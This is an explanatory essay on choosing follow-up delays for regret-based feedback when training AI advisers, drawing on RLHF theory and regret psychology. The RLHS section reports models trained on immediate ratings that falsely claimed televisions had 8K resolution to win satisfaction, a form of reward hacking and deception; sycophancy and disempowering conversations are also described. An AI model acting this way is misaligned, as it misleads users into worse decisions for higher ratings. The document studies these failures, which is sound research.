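# When to ask people whether they regret decisions made with AI advice

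## What is being chosen when a follow-up date is set?

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of the answers. People usually give those judgments during or right after the conversation, before they have acted on any of the advice. A developer could instead ask people some time after a decision how much they regret it. An answer that is then used as training data is a regret label, and the time between the decision and the question is the follow-up horizon. No published study appears to have trained a model on regret reported years later, so predictions about the effect of a long horizon have to rely on related evidence.

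Suppose a user with a secure job asks an AI whether to take an offer from a younger company. The AI advises her to take it, and she does. The developer could ask whether she regrets the decision the same day, after a week, after a year or after ten years. On the first day she knows how the conversation went and how the decision feels. A week later she may have seen how her old colleagues took the news. After a year she knows the new manager, the hours and whether the company kept its promises. After ten years she can see where the move led, though she may no longer remember clearly why she made it. By setting the date, the developer chooses which of these states of knowledge and feeling will shape the AI's later advice to other people.

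Requests like hers are common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sampled one million conversations, kept one per user, and found that roughly 6% of those they kept sought guidance on a personal decision. Of these, 26%, or nearly ten thousand conversations, concerned work and careers. People also report acting on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But Anthropic could not see what people did after their conversations ended, and its researchers proposed follow-up interviews to find out.

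### How a judgment becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of training an AI on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Current systems also go through other kinds of training, but human preferences enter through RLHF.

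The usual unit of data is a pair. A person sees two replies to the same request, in this case one that advises the user to go and one that advises her to stay, and picks the better. The reward model turns many such picks into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

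$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. During training the reward model pays a penalty of −log P for each pair, where P is the probability it gave to the reply that the person in fact chose. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so the scores move until the predicted preferences match the recorded ones as closely as they can.

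Suppose 100 people in the user's position compare the two replies on the day, and 60 prefer "go". The best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.4 in favour of going. A year later the same people compare the same two replies, and only 40 prefer "go". The difference is now about 0.4 in favour of staying, so training towards high scores pushes the AI towards advising people to stay. Real preferences could shift in the opposite direction or not at all. In any case, the formula contains no term for time, and the reward model treats whatever answers it receives as the preference.

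*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that ordinary preference data record judgments made under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often under time pressure. The delay before follow-up is another such condition, and developers seldom vary it.

Regret labels also fit the paired format badly. After a year the user cannot really compare the two replies, because she has lived through the consequences of only one. A developer could pair her report with that of a similar person whom the AI advised to stay, and count the advice that left less regret as the winner. But the two people will differ in ways nobody recorded. The alternative is to drop the pairs and fit the score to single reports of "regret" or "no regret", much as the outcome reward models that Lambert describes learn from single solutions marked correct or incorrect. Training then depends on how readily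 different people admit to regret. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait in *RLHS* by collecting judgments after simulated outcomes.

### Felt regret and the machine-learning measure

Psychologists use "regret" for an emotion, which Zeelenberg (1999) defines as the negative feeling that comes with realising or imagining that one's present situation would have been better had one acted differently. In machine learning, the field that would use these labels, regret is also a technical term for a quantity that does not depend on anyone's feelings. For problems in which a program must repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives the standard definition of regret as the expected gap between what the program gains and what it would have gained by always taking the option with the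 highest expected reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies the technical notion of regret to human judgments. It measures the regret of a single choice as V* − Q*, where V* is the expected value of the situation if one chooses as well as possible from then on, and Q* is the expected value of making this particular choice and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The best choice has zero regret, however it turns out.

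In the job example, suppose staying is worth 8, while going has a 70% chance of working out, worth 13, and a 30% chance of failing, worth 3. Going has an expected value of 10, so it is the better choice and has zero technical regret, while staying has a technical regret of 2. If the user goes and the company fails, she ends up with 3 instead of 8 and may well feel regret, even though neither she nor the AI chose badly given what they knew. If going had been the worse bet but had worked out by luck, she would feel no regret, even though her decision had positive technical regret. If everyone whose move fails reports regret and nobody else does, 30% of the people who move on sound advice will report regret. The developer can learn little from that rate without comparing it with the rate among people who stayed.

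Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge a decision either by its quality or by how it turned out, and that the wording of the question and prior training can influence which they do. They compare judging by outcome to praising someone for buying a winning lottery ticket. The follow-up date probably influences people too. On the first day there is no outcome yet, so the user can judge only the decision as it looked. A year later she has to make an effort to keep the outcome out of her answer. From here on, "regret" alone means the felt kind.

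### Disappointment, dissatisfaction and low happiness

Surveys often measure something close to regret rather than regret itself. The closest emotion is disappointment. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) links regret to cases where another choice would have been better, and disappointment to outcomes that fall short of what one expected. In one of the studies it reviews, people recalled an intense episode of either emotion and rated it on nine-point scales. Those recalling regret reported a stronger urge to kick themselves (7.1 against 5.2), and those recalling disappointment felt more powerless (7.1 against 5.8). Among dissatisfied customers, those who wished they had picked another service provider tended to switch, while those whose provider had done worse than expected tended to complain. A satisfaction score would not have separated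 the two groups.

Asking people how much regret they feel may not separate regret from disappointment. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, had 333 Italian students imagine missing an important work meeting, either through their own decision or through events outside their control. Some students answered the single question "How much regret do you feel?" on a seven-point scale, and others answered the same question about disappointment. Their answers did not distinguish the two situations. Even when outside events were to blame, ratings were higher for regret (5.1) than for disappointment (4.5). Other students rated statements that never name the emotion, including "I wish I had made a different choice" and "I feel responsible for what happened to me". Their average agreement with those two was 5.4 when the decision was their own and 2.9 when it was not.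 The students only imagined the mishap, and they answered in Italian, so the English word "regret" might work better. Still, a developer who wants regret labels has good reason to ask about the choice and about responsibility without naming the emotion.

Advice makes regret harder to measure because users may not feel fully responsible for their decisions. In experiments reported by Zeelenberg and colleagues, people attributed more regret to someone who had chosen a bad outcome than to someone who had received it from a random procedure. A user who followed an AI's advice falls somewhere between these cases, because she made the choice but relied on the AI. If the decision turns out badly, she may blame the AI and feel let down by it, and a question about regret would then understate how badly the advice served her.

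Low happiness is further from regret, since it involves no comparison with the other path. The user can be miserable in the new job but glad she left because her old employer has since closed, or she can be content and still think she should have stayed. Wishing the past had been different is not always regret either. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, note that a person can wish to have bought Apple shares in the late 1970s without the self-reproach that regret involves. A strict regret label therefore records the judgment "I should have chosen otherwise", and surveys of satisfaction or happiness can substitute for it only with a caveat.

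### Action, inaction and the status quo

Psychologists distinguish regret over actions from regret over inactions. The distinction matters for the follow-up date because, as Gilovich and Medvec found, people tend to regret actions more in the short run and inactions more in the long run. An action here means a departure from the status quo, so leaving the job is an action and staying is an inaction.

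The distinction between action and inaction regrets is not clean. Gilovich and Medvec concede that every action implies a corresponding inaction. Someone who regrets joining the Navy at 18 might regret the Navy itself, or all the things it kept him from doing. They classified each regret by what the person stressed, and two judges using that rule agreed on 204 of 213 regrets. Under the same rule, a user who says after a year "I should never have taken that job" has an action regret. If the user says "I should have stayed and finished my qualification", it counts as an inaction regret, though it concerns the same decision and the same wish to have stayed.

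The status quo can be unclear. If her old employer was about to close the department, staying would have preserved very little. If she had already resigned when she turned to the AI, the new job was the default, and going back would have been the action. Someone who considers an offer for a month and then writes a letter of refusal has also made a choice, even if nothing in her life changes. For training purposes, the safest rule is to define the status quo as whatever would have continued if the user had done nothing after the conversation, and to record it at that time. If it were coded from what she says ten years later, the coding could change with how she has come to tell the story.

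### Caution, boldness and what a person prefers on reflection

The same baseline defines caution and boldness in an AI. When the outcome is uncertain, a cautious AI tends to advise keeping things as they are, and a bold one tends to advise change. If labels from a longer horizon raise the reward model's score for "go" relative to "stay" on the same request, across many uncertain cases, the longer horizon makes the AI bolder; if they lower it, the AI becomes more cautious. Both words describe what the AI recommends rather than its tone, so advice to resign is bold even when surrounded by warnings. Cautious advice isn't always safer, since staying with a failing employer may be riskier than leaving. Boldness is also distinct from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user. In one of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, an AI tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan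 "sounds like the right call". That advice is bold, but it is bad because the AI endorses the idea without testing it.

Judging whether a shift in either direction would be an improvement requires a standard other than the labels. A natural one is the person's reflective preferences, meaning what she would prefer after adequate information and careful thought, free of passing distortion. Her answer won't automatically reflect these preferences on any date. On the first day, she lacks information about the new job. After ten years she has plenty, but her memory has faded and her tastes may have changed, and it is debatable whether she is still the right judge of what she wanted when she was younger. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that collects ratings of AI answers both immediately and after a related later event, and expressly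 leaves open which of the two is the "correct" preference.

A developer choosing a date therefore first has to know whether training on regret reported after a year or a decade would make an AI more cautious or bolder than training on ratings given on the day. The developer must also decide whether to pool answers from several dates, which means training on them as if they were one kind of data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from different people does not recover a neutral "human preference", only a single score that reflects how the sampling and the fitting procedure weighted everyone. Pooling answers from different dates creates the same problem. In the invented example above, pooling the 60% who preferred "go" on the day with the 40% who preferred it a year later gives a score difference of exactly zero, which matches the group's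 view at neither date. If the answers conflict, someone also has to decide which date has the best claim to express what the user prefers on reflection, and more data on how regret changes cannot settle that alone.

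## What happens when people rate AI advice again later?

A few research groups have asked people about AI advice a second time, minutes to weeks after the conversation. The later answers often differ from the immediate ratings. The reason for the difference matters as much as its size when choosing a follow-up date, because a person may have learned how the advice turned out or may only have had more time to think about it.

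### How immediate ratings reward raised expectations

Liang and colleagues give the most developed argument for waiting. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. An AI can therefore earn higher ratings either by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

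Their formal version starts from what the user gains after the conversation ends at step k:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, r is the value of that combination to her, and γ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. Let EU(s, z) stand for the expected value of this sum when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. An immediate rating approximates the foresight value of the conversation, and a rating after a simulated outcome approximates its hindsight value:

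$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where the state s comes from. The foresight value takes s from b(z), the user's beliefs after the conversation, which the AI can change by talking to her. The hindsight value uses P, the predictions of a world model, which is a program that simulates outcomes and doesn't need the conversation as input. The user's state of mind still affects what she does in the simulation, but it no longer affects the estimate of what happens as a result.

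Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K and she is 95% convinced, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying it. An honest chatbot leaves her expecting 0, so she rates the lying chatbot higher if asked immediately. Now suppose a world model gives that set a 30% chance of having 8K. In the simulation, buying it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, however persuasive the chatbot was, so the lying chatbot scores below the honest one's 0.

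The world model in this example is wrong, since the true chance is zero, but the chatbot cannot exploit the error by talking. This is the method's main advantage, but errors can still do harm. A world model that wrongly gave the set a 70% chance would value the purchase at 0.4, and the method would still favour the lie.

The formula also includes a follow-up horizon of N steps. Liang and colleagues require only that it be long enough for the user to experience the outcomes. One evening may be enough for a television, but a year and ten years both seem defensible for a new job, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

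### Ratings before and after a simulated outcome

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model played the customer, who could choose one of three options or none. The adviser could see every option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The larger model also compared pairs of conversations to provide the training judgments. In the ordinary version, it judged only the interaction. In the version called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Each kind of advice had 11,000 comparisons, and 10,000 of them were used for training.

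The researchers then scored what the customer got. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while this "true utility" fell, becoming negative in the shopping task. With hindsight ratings, both rose. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the hindsight model told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

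The researchers also tested two of the trained models on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the immediate-rating model and ten used the hindsight model. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and read answers that the models had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

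| | Immediate-rating model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two models equally good. For the immediate-rating model, those ratings also showed no significant correlation with true utility. Its ratings later fell, while the hindsight model's held steady. This suggests that the fall wasn't simply due to people becoming more critical when asked again, since that should have lowered ratings in both groups.

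But the experiment varied information far more than time. Participants gave both ratings in the same session, and those who had bought something read a short factual message in between. Their memories had no time to fade, and they had not lived with the product. The researchers also assigned the requirement, so a participant could not discover that she had never really wanted 8K, whereas someone who changes jobs may well discover after a year that she never really wanted what she was looking for. The results therefore strongly support letting people see an outcome before they judge, but provide little evidence about how long to wait after that.

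Anthropic's researchers found a similar gap between approval and later regret in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give users a distorted picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that are not authentically their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe forms occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though more often in personal areas such as relationships. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential.

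According to a report on the research by The Decoder, a technology news site, approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or plans. Some users wished they had trusted their own intuition, and some blamed the AI for foolish things they had done. The pattern did not hold for users who had adopted false beliefs about reality, probably because people who still believe something false have no reason to regret acting on it. Asking them later helps only if they have learned by then that the belief was false.

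This evidence comes from real decisions, but it is weaker than the shopping experiment as evidence of how ratings change over time, because the researchers compared different groups of conversations instead of asking the same people to rate the same advice twice. Users who come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong may also differ from those who say nothing. Still, Liang and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern of high approval at first and low approval after people act on the advice.

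### Why people revise their ratings within days

Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked the same people about the same AI answers twice, immediately and again later. Their browser tool, BITE, ran on eight people's computers for two weeks while they used AI chatbots as usual. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated both times, an average of 44 hours apart. The tool showed people the original exchange again for the second rating, so they did not have to rely on memory.

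Participants rated the answers on five-point scales, and most revised ratings were less favorable to the AI. Among the ratings that changed, trust fell in 32 of 40, relevance in 36 of 54, accuracy in 20 of 23, and clarity in all 29. Participants rated 15 answers as more harmful the second time and none as less harmful. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points over all the pairs, which was the only statistically significant change (p = .045).

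The p-values show that there was little data. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test to compare the two sets of ratings. For 29 independent changes all in the same direction, this test would give a p-value far below .001. They report .068 for clarity, which is roughly what the test gives for four such changes. They probably averaged each participant's ratings before testing, which is reasonable because ratings by the same person aren't independent, but it leaves at most eight data points. A common correction for testing five qualities would also lower the significance threshold to .01, and the result for trust would not meet that threshold. If the first ratings were close to the top of the scale, random variation alone could produce more decreases than increases.

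The interviews are more informative, because participants explained what had changed their minds. Some had tried the advice. One participant, whose conversation was not among the 71, followed an AI's recipe, found parts of it confusing, turned to YouTube for help and ended up with less food than expected. Others had checked the advice against another source. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues before a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Checking could also improve a rating. A participant who read several papers after discussing a school project raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

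Another reason was that the questions prompted people to reconsider the conversation. One participant said that repeated surveys had made her more aware of the AI's habit of affirming whatever she told it. Her judgment may have improved, but the surveys helped to change it. A developer who collects regret labels will face the same problem, because people who expect a question about regret may start to look for reasons to regret their decision.

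Homework made up 69% of the conversations BITE recorded, while shopping accounted for 9.6% and travel for 5.8%. Careers and relationships came up less often. Two days are often enough to find out whether a homework answer was right, but not whether leaving a job was wise. Participants also rated the AI's answers rather than their own decisions, so even a larger version of the study would not have measured regret directly.

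### Missed opportunities leave few traces

RLHS and BITE both capture outcomes mainly when someone acts. In the reverse of the television example, a suitable 8K set is on sale, but the chatbot wrongly says there is none, and the shopper leaves with nothing. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, non-buyers receive no further information before their second rating, and they cannot register regret because they have nothing to keep or return. The loss does appear in true utility, because the shopper scores 0 when she could have scored up to 1. But the researchers could calculate that score only because they knew every product and requirement, which a developer advising people on careers would not know.

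Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers buy something and 10 of them return it. Of the 60 who buy nothing, 20 have overlooked a set that would have suited them. Thirty people have made a poor decision, but the records contain only the 10 returns. If the chatbot becomes more discouraging and half of the 10 disappointed buyers no longer buy, returns fall to 5. The chatbot appears to have improved, even if it has also talked other people out of good purchases.

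BITE has a similar gap for a different reason. It prompts users for a second rating when they open a Gmail message that matches an earlier conversation in topic and vocabulary. Gebreegziabher and colleagues set the vocabulary threshold at a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, which means that at least half of all the distinct words in the two texts must appear in both. A traveller who books a trip receives a confirmation that can trigger the question, but one who decides against the trip usually receives nothing comparable. A matching email doesn't always mean that the user acted, since a reminder about an unfinished booking could also trigger the question. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may miss abandoned plans.

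Anthropic's analysis probably has the same weakness. A user who sent an angry message written by an AI can come back and describe the damage, but one who turned down an offer on the AI's advice may not learn for years, if ever, what she gave up. All three sources therefore offer better evidence about harmful actions than about missed opportunities. Training an AI on such data could make it more cautious.

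Contacting everyone on a fixed date, whether or not they have acted, is a simple solution to part of this problem. The follow-up can then at least include the person who stayed in her job, but she still won't know what the other job would have been like. A simulation could show her a plausible version, and Liang and colleagues tested a form of RLHS in which the evaluator receives the full set of hindsight information. That information is much easier to provide for a choice between three televisions than for a choice between two careers.

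### What remains after several weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest fixed-date follow-up of AI advice among these studies, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, so the study largely avoided the dropout that is a serious problem in longer surveys.

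At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. People followed career advice somewhat less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%). They were about as likely to act on high-stakes recommendations as on low-stakes ones. These figures are self-reported and may be too high, but they suggest that an AI's advice about a job can affect what people do.

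When Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was almost exactly as large in the control group, which had only received suggestions about hobbies. This may be because people who follow suggestions are more motivated, or more inclined to give positive answers. A developer who surveyed only people who took an AI's advice could not notice this, and would credit the advice with a benefit it may not have produced.

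Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up a few weeks later. An immediate measure of well-being would therefore have counted against conversations about real problems, whereas immediate ratings in the shopping experiment were too favourable to the worse model. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct immediate ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

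None of this is a measure of regret, and the follow-up came too early for many career decisions to have had much effect.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues that followed career plans for longer. Participants spent four days choosing a goal, preparing for an obstacle, planning three steps and imagining their future selves. One group did these exercises in conversation with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and the other did them in a written journal. Participants answered questionnaires about career identity at the end of the programme and a month later. The AI group finished the programme less committed to their career plans.

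Lower commitment could mean that the AI helped people see the flaws in a bad plan, or that it weakened their confidence in a good one. A commitment score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Asking the same people a year or more later whether they should have kept to the original plan might help distinguish them, because by then some of them would know how changing or keeping it had turned out.

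### Regret about relying on an AI

A regret label can also reflect how someone feels about the source of the advice. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked 87 people to pick the most useful variables from an unfamiliar set of customer data and turn them into charts for a manager. Some participants worked alone. The rest could request up to ten suggestions, which the interface attributed to an AI, a human expert, a group of analysts or nobody in particular, depending on the participant's group. Every group's suggestions came from the same list of seven relevant and three irrelevant variables.

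Afterwards, participants rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot). The median was 5 for the AI, 2 for the expert, 2 for the group of analysts and 3.5 for guidance without a named source. Yet people in the AI group rated the value its guidance added more highly than the expert and analyst groups rated theirs, and said they had relied on it slightly more. In a statistical model that accounted for how people judged the guidance, the AI label still raised regret by about 1.5 points compared with the group of analysts.

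Each group had only 17 or 18 members, and four people in every group with access to guidance never requested any, so their answers about relying on it are hard to interpret. Participants also answered right after the task, before any manager had seen the charts, so the difference reflects how they felt about the source and the process without knowing the consequences. We don't know whether the difference would shrink after a year, when there were real results to consider.

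If the label always makes regret over AI advice 1.5 points higher than regret over human advice, it doesn't affect training on comparisons between two AI replies, because the reward model uses only differences. But it would make the AI look worse than it is when a developer compares AI advice with human advice. Asking people whether they wish they had chosen differently, without mentioning the AI, might reduce this effect.

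*Tailored to you* reports a five-day Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked with an AI about relationships every day. After the last conversation, they reported how much they regretted sharing information or the decisions they had made during the study. Giving the AI personal information about them made no significant difference to how much regret they reported. Over the five days, people in all groups came to see the AI as more competent and more useful. If the same happens over months of use, people may judge old advice partly by their current opinion of the AI, which would make it harder to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of continued use.

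In these studies, the questions closest to regret came within five days of the advice, while the follow-ups that lasted weeks focused on well-being or career identity.

| Work | When people answered again | Who took part | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Same session, after a simulated outcome | 200 people | Satisfaction; keeping or returning a purchase | Ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for the immediate-rating model and stayed level for the hindsight model |
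| Narechania and colleagues | Directly after one task | 87 people | Regret over relying on guidance | Median of 5 for an AI and 2 for an expert |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | 44 hours on average | 8 people, 71 pairs of ratings | Quality of the AI's answer | Trust fell by 0.38 points |
| *Tailored to you* | End of five days | 992 people | Regret over disclosures or decisions | No significant effect of personalisation |
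| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | 2,302 people | Well-being; whether advice helped | No lasting difference from talking about hobbies |
| *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* | End of the programme and one month later | Students and a national online sample | Career identity | Less commitment to career plans at the end of the programme with an AI |
| Sharma and colleagues | No fixed date | 1.5 million conversations | Approval of the AI's replies | Higher approval where disempowerment potential was greater |

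## Does regret move from actions to inactions as time passes, and why?

No follow-up of AI advice has lasted long enough to show how regret changes over the years, but psychologists have compared recent regrets with old ones since the 1990s. They were trying to explain a contradiction. In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Mr. Paul considered switching his shares from company A to company B but kept them in A. Mr. George switched his from company B to company A. Each would have been $1,200 better off had he decided differently, yet 92% of respondents expected George to feel more regret. The usual explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did, as George would, than to imagine having done something they didn't.

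Gilovich and Medvec noticed that people looking back on their lives mostly seem to complain about what they failed to do, such as work harder at college or spend more time with their children. They suggested that regret shifts towards inactions over time because regret over a failure to act has a longer "half life". If people instead regretted actions more at every date, regret labels would always weigh more heavily against advice to change than against advice to stay.

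### Surveys, a scenario and people's own regrets

Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults picked at random from the directory of Syracuse, New York, and 45 (75%) said they regretted things they had not done more than things they had done. Because those people might simply have had more inactions to regret, the researchers then asked 30 adults around Chicago to think of their single greatest regret of each kind and choose the worse one. Twenty-one (70%) chose the inaction.

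They also asked 77 people, from undergraduates to nursing-home residents, to describe their biggest regrets, without mentioning actions or inactions. Of the regrets about things within the person's control, 63% were inactions. Eleven were about an interest the person had never pursued, while nobody regretted the time spent on a hobby, even one they had given up. In the category closest to the job example, seven people regretted missing a career opportunity or making too little effort, and three regretted a bad career decision or wasted effort. The pattern was reversed for money, with two regrets about transactions not made and six about unwise ones. These counts are too small to support a rule for either area, but they suggest that the balance between regretted actions and inactions could depend on what people ask an AI about.

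To test whether regret changes over time, Gilovich and Medvec wrote a scenario about two students, Dave and Jim, who are moderately satisfied with their university and agonise over whether to transfer. Dave stays and Jim transfers, and both come to wish they had done the opposite. Of 80 Cornell undergraduates, 76% thought Jim would feel more regret on learning of his mistake, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. Students might have changed their answer only because they were asked a second question, so the researchers also put each question to a separate group. The results were almost the same, with 76% naming Jim in the short term and 62% naming Dave in the long run.

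The scenario is the part of the 1994 studies most like the choice between two jobs, because both students face the same decision and it is clear which option is the status quo. But the undergraduates were predicting how strangers would feel. They also knew that both decisions had turned out badly, whereas a person who stays in a job may never learn that leaving would have been better.

Only one study compared people's own regrets from two periods. Gilovich and Medvec approached 32 adults in public places in Ithaca, New York. Each recalled the action and the inaction they most regretted from the past week, and then did the same for their whole life. The share who regretted the action more was 53% for the past week but only 16% for their whole life.

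This study, the fifth in the series, is the main evidence that actual regret follows the pattern, but it is weak evidence. The 53% for the past week is close to an even split, so the study did not show that people regret recent actions more than recent inactions. The statistical test used only people whose answers differed between the two periods. Gilovich and Medvec report that 93% of those people changed in the predicted direction. Together with the other percentages, this implies 13 out of 14 people.

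### Repeating the studies with larger samples

*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the five studies with 988 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The original pattern appeared again, though with much weaker effects, in the first survey question and both versions of the transfer scenario, but not in the study of people's own regrets. The work began as a University of Hong Kong thesis, and Yeung published it with Gilad Feldman in 2022.

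Yeung reports the effects as Cramér's V. When people choose between two answers and an even split is the baseline, V is the gap between the two shares, so a split of 75% to 25% gives 0.50. The table uses this to convert Yeung's values to approximate percentages. It also includes a later replication by Richardson and Gilovich.

| Question | Gilovich and Medvec | Yeung | Richardson and Gilovich |
|---|---|---|---|
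| Regret more over one's life | 75% inactions | About 63% inactions | Not asked |
| Scenario, short term, same people asked about both periods | 76% the mover | About 62% the mover | Not asked |
| Scenario, long run, same people asked about both periods | 64% the stayer | About 58% the stayer | Not asked |
| Scenario, short term, separate groups | 76% the mover | About 62% the mover | Not asked |
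| Scenario, long run, separate groups | 62% the stayer | About 55% the stayer | Not asked |
| Own worst recent regret | 53% the action | No clear majority | 58% the action |
| Own worst lifetime regret | 84% the inaction | No clear majority | 51% the action |

Yeung suggests that "action" may have meant different things in different studies. In the scenario, acting means changing something, while in the question about people's own regrets, it means doing something. Someone who stays late at work every evening is doing something but changing nothing. Caution and boldness in an AI depend on change, so the scenario's definition fits them better. Another possible explanation is that people share a belief about how regret develops that does not match what they feel. The studies that replicated best asked for predictions about other people or for a general impression of one's life, and such a belief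 could influence both kinds of answer.

Yeung also found that people assigned more responsibility to actions than to inactions in both the short and the long term. If that is right, the shift in regret is not explained by people gradually ceasing to hold themselves responsible for what they did.

*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) revisited the study that had failed, using data from an exhibit at Mindworks, a psychology museum in Chicago. Some visitors received a card for their biggest regrets of the last few days, and others received one for their biggest regrets in life so far. They wrote down one thing they had done and one they had not done, then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. In about a year, 2,600 visitors left usable answers.

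Of the visitors who considered the last few days, 58% regretted the action more, compared with 51% of those who considered their whole life. This seven-point difference is statistically significant, but the effect size (w) is only 0.065, and psychologists usually call even 0.1 small. The difference in the original study was 37 points. Visitors who looked back over their whole life were about evenly split, rather than mostly regretting the inaction, and Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication.

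Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were young. A child's "life to this point" is short, and in 1994 Gilovich and Medvec had found that adolescents were equally divided between the two kinds of regret, perhaps because they might still do the things they had left undone. But age can explain only part of the result. If adults still chose inactions as often as in Ithaca, a crowd that was half adolescents would have chosen the inaction about 67% of the time, and the museum's visitors chose it 49% of the time. For age to explain that figure, nearly all the visitors would have had to be adolescents, or the younger children would have had to regret actions much more often than inactions. Richardson and Gilovich also mention noise in the answers as a possible explanation, since visitors read the instructions themselves and often answered in company.

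Together, the replications support a modest shift in what people regret as they look further back, but not the large reversal found among the 32 people in Ithaca. A developer's ten-year labels would therefore probably differ from one-week labels by less than the Ithaca result suggests.

### More common, but less intense

The studies so far measure how often people choose an inaction as the worse regret, but not how strong each regret is. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) tried to measure both in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* They sent a postal survey to 3,000 people drawn at random from New Zealand's electoral roll and analysed answers from 500. Each person described the greatest regret of their life, dated it and rated its intensity from 1 to 9. The regretted events had happened almost 22 years earlier, on average.

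Inactions were slightly more common, at 54%, but people who named an action rated their regret as more intense (6.27 against 5.71). The 1994 theory predicts that regret over inactions should grow relative to regret over actions as the years pass. Towers and colleagues instead estimated that the gap in intensity widened by about 0.02 points for each year since the decision, with a 90% probability that it does widen over time. Their model puts the gap at only 0.08 points for a very recent decision, so nearly all of the estimated difference comes from older regrets.

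Two other features of the decision mattered more. People reported more intense regret when the decision broke one of their own rules for living (0.82 points) or concerned family, friendship or romance rather than areas such as work or money (0.62 points). A user who broke her own rule of putting family first by leaving a secure job might therefore feel more regret than expected from the distinction between action and inaction.

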